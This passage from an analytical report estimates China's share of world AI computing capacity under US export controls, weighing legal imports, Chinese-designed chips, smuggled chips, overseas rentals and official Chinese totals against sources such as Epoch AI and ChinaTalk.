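China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, which is higher than both of the other figures. If those chips supply 10% of the world's capacity, the average AI chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere.

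ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 per chip.

That conversion suits training better than inference (running a finished model). When a model generates text, its speed often depends on how fast the chip reads from memory, not how fast it multiplies. The H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may serve users better than an H100. By that measure, China's 1.5 million H20s would count as 1.5 million H100s or more, about seven times their count in the usual unit.

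China's share of inference capacity would not rise by the same factor, because newer chips in the United States also have faster memory. Epoch AI has begun to measure inference capacity separately, with an index that includes memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country's share by this index could differ considerably from its share by peak FLOP/s.

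### Outside the United States and China

The customs estimate leaves about 18% of world capacity for all other countries combined, compared with about 10% in the 2025 cluster count. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the more likely cause is that the older method found fewer of the machines in those countries. A hyperscaler might spread its chips over several foreign data centres without announcing a cluster at any of them.

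Europe looks very weak in comparisons of large sites. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to hold less capacity than one Amazon site in Indiana. In the 2025 cluster data, the European Union's known clusters in March had about a fifth of the capacity that Amazon's Indiana cluster added that July.

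But reported sites are probably only a small part of Europe's capacity. If the world has at least 15 million H100-equivalents, an 18% share is at least 2.7 million. The clusters known in the European Union in early 2025 totaled less than 60,000, and even if they had grown tenfold since, they would make up less than a quarter of the 2.7 million. The comparison with Indiana is therefore better evidence about where developers can train the largest models than about Europe's share of all AI chips.

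In the Gulf states, planned computing capacity far exceeds the capacity shown to be running. The Emirati sites counted in TRG's ranking were all only planned in 2025. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. The first phase of Stargate UAE would equal less than 2% of that total, while the largest phase, planned for 2030, would exceed it.

War has made the timetable for the Gulf's planned data centres less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Customs records are a better test of the region's progress than announcements, which include campuses that have not yet imported any chips.

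In South-East Asia, the difficulty is establishing who owns and controls the chips that have arrived. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported Nvidia hardware worth $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that this made Megaspeed the region's largest importer of such hardware, and adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. At the $40,000 per chip assumed above, $4.6 billion would buy about 115,000 AI chips. Chinese companies could use the hardware remotely even though it is in South-East Asia.

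Governments in the region do not necessarily know more. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names.

The gap between location and ownership appears throughout the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services, and records which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither ownership nor location is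 enough to show that a government has control.

Most countries have little AI capacity by either measure, but their people still use AI. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) counts users in nearly 150 countries and describes the infrastructure as largely controlled by the United States and China. Hilbert's argument for measuring bandwidth applies to these users, who can reach a distant chip through an ordinary internet connection. It applies less well to their governments, which can't inspect a data centre in another country or stop its owner from cutting them off.

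## China's share under export controls

US export controls lower China's measured share by reducing the capacity that Chinese companies can buy or make and by giving owners of restricted chips a reason to hide them. Counts of known clusters omit hidden chips, and counts based on chip sales attribute them to buyers in other countries.

China gets its AI computing capacity from legally imported chips, chips from Chinese designers, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. The evidence is best for legal imports and worst for rented chips.

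### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded these limits, so Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that were about as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The US Commerce Department restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

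In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20 chip. It lifted the restriction in July, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China.

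*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described H200 deliveries to China as negligible in July 2026. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China.

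Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also covered rented computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" capacity to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies.

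On 29 November, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that the US would tighten its export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### Legal imports

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips worth about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Grouping its figures by the rules in force at the time shows what the controls did:

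| Period | Main chips | Number bought | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 | 0.31 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 | 0.65 |
| After October 2023 | H20 | 1,528,000 | 245,000 | 0.16 |

The average chip bought by Chinese companies still got faster after the first export rule, because the H800 was a newer design than the A100. The second rule cut the average chip's speed by three-quarters. Chinese companies then bought more than six times as many chips as before, but those chips provided only about 60% more capacity than the earlier purchases.

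The table leaves out the H200. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import into the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 matches an H100 in peak arithmetic speed, so this stockpile has more capacity than all the purchases in the table. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on the counting method. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but customs statistics list it separately, and Chinese developers can't use chips that are in storage.

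### Chinese-designed chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips total about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of these, and chips from nine smaller companies make up the rest. Few Ascends leave China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling them abroad.

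Many of these chips were designed in China but use dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, in breach of US controls. That is more than the 1.9 million needed for the 600,000 single-die and 650,000 double-die Ascends in ChinaTalk's count.

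Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The gap in computing capacity is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei's capacity at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, even though it generously assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

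Satellite images give some idea of where the chips go. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, then estimated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for modern AI chips. In the other two, colour traces left by moving fan blades helped show which buildings were running.

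Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three operating buildings with 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the Ascend models it was selling about four months before the building opened. On that basis, they estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

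Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Horinger is not an independent check on Huawei's production, because the images show cooling equipment, not chips, and the chip models come from Epoch AI's sales estimates.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of that number, one from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and one from evidence of sales inside China.

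The first estimate starts with the chips reported as missing or diverted in indictments and press investigations. These come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of them. Epoch AI reduces the figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

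The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with average sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips each that year. It then adds an allowance for chips that reach users without going through these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

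Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, which produces a narrower range than either method gives alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods probably share some errors, because the same chips can appear in the evidence for both.

Other estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. The earliest, for 2024 alone, came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling probably undermines the controls significantly. Epoch AI compares the medians as follows:

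| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in computing capacity. The capacity gap is larger mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast Blackwell models. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. The totals also depend heavily on single cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one US indictment.

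Trade records are a more independent source. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. At $40,000 per chip, that difference would buy 80,000 chips, equivalent to 80,000 H100s if they were H100s or 200,000 if they were Blackwell B200s. Both figures are below Epoch AI's range, but they cover trade with only one country.

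The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. It finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts is total power, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would provide more capacity for the same power. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026, so it may include almost a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not.

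### Chips rented abroad

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count towards China's share by use. ChinaTalk's median estimate for them is 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than for any other source of Chinese capacity. It added up estimates for known projects, mostly in South-East Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Chinese companies built some of the projects themselves, so part of this capacity may also count towards China's share by ownership.

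Most of the traffic during a large training run is between chips in the same data centre, so the developer's distance hardly affects it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these overseas chips for such runs, but the extra time data takes to travel to and from China is a weak reason for that doubt.

The November 2026 rule could shrink this capacity quickly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. China's share by use could therefore fall in 2027 even if the number of chips inside China keeps growing.

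### Adding up the parts

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners held just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, based on an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million worldwide cited by ChinaTalk. Including smuggled chips in China's share would not change the world total.

| Smuggling estimate | Added to China | China's total | China's share |
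|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.29 million | 6.5% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.66 million | 8.3% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.6 million | 13% |

These shares are slightly higher than the 6% to 11% calculated earlier, which used a rounded figure of one third for smuggled chips' share of China's total.

The ownership estimate also omits chips from the nine smaller Chinese designers, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. The world total omits them too, so they have to be added to both China's total and the world's. With the median smuggling estimate, China's share is then 9.2%, close to the 10% from customs records.

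Adding the chips rented abroad raises China's share by use to about 14%. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents gives the same share, and its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million gives 9% to 24%. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on the computation needed to train and run China's models, also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

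### China's official total

Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflop/s for June 2025. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 800,000 H100s, roughly half of the 1.66 million in the table.

Much of the difference arises because the figures are for different dates. China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports an official figure of 1,590 exaflop/s for the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to the total that includes the median smuggling estimate, but the match may be a coincidence. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese-designed chips add up to 1.36 million H100-equivalents, so the official figure would leave only about 240,000 for smuggled chips.

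The official statements also don't specify the number format. An unsigned web notice, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, describes the July 2026 figure as 16-bit, but this is weak evidence. If the 2025 total includes 8-bit ratings, it represents fewer H100s, as few as 800,000 if all of it is 8-bit. It is also unclear whether owners report smuggled chips to the government, or whether the total includes uninstalled chips.

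The growth in the official total is another reason to treat it with caution. It rose by the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in the second half of 2025, when legal imports had nearly stopped. For the whole year, Huawei produced the equivalent of at most about 600,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 480,000. Half of that combined supply would be about 540,000, so some of the official increase probably came from wider reporting rather than new chips.

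Growth has since slowed. China's reported intelligent computing capacity was 1,882 exaflop/s in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) and 2,400 exaflop/s in June, 51% more than at the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

### Why China's share fell

China's share in the count of GPU clusters fell from about 40% in early 2022 to 15% in March 2025, and its share by ownership has also fallen. Greater secrecy explains little of the drop in the cluster data, because the data covered more of IDC's total for China in 2024 than in 2020.

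The H20 provides the strongest case that export controls reduced China's share. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI, and got computing capacity equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, a price consistent with the H100 sales in Epoch AI's smuggling data, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. The additional 500,000 would have raised China's share at the end of 2025 from 8.3% to about 10.5%.

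The other explanation is that US companies spent much more. Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent about $270 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity that year as in 2024. In a market growing this fast, a country has to expand just as fast to keep its share.

Spending seems to explain more of the gap between US and Chinese capacity than performance per dollar does. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025. With equal capacity per dollar, the United States would have four times China's capacity. It has at least 8.6 times as much if US companies own at least 71% of the world total and China has 8.3%. On these rough figures, spending accounts for a factor of four and lower capacity per dollar for a factor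 of about two. But the controls may also have reduced Chinese spending by limiting the chips that companies could buy.

Beijing's own limits, first on the H20 and then on the H200, have also helped hold down China's share since mid-2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal 3% of world capacity at the end of 2025, but probably little more than 1% of the much larger total by November 2026. AsiaOne attributes their delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology. The US controls probably contributed to that reluctance, so their effect is hard to separate from that of Beijing's limits.

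### Do the controls speed up Chinese chip-making?

Critics, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Some evidence on the demand side supports this. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing capacity in China, and its chip output is set to nearly double in 2026.

The supply side looks much worse. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, used dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) from South Korean companies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips planned for that year, about 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign memory, and another 80,000 use smuggled memory. These roughly 510,000 chips make up about two-fifths of Huawei's expected computing capacity. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower type of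 memory instead.

If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on chip-making equipment also limit its manufacturing partner SMIC, whose best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new chips. Controls on finished chips create customers for Huawei, but controls on equipment and memory keep it from supplying them all. Nobody can observe how much Huawei would have produced without these controls.

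Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the ratio of US computing capacity to the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent:

| US policy | 2030 ratio if Chinese chip-making grows slowly | 2030 ratio if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

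Even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese chip-making grew fast, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as with looser controls and slow growth. In these scenarios, the extra Chinese production could at most cancel out the effect of strict controls by 2030.
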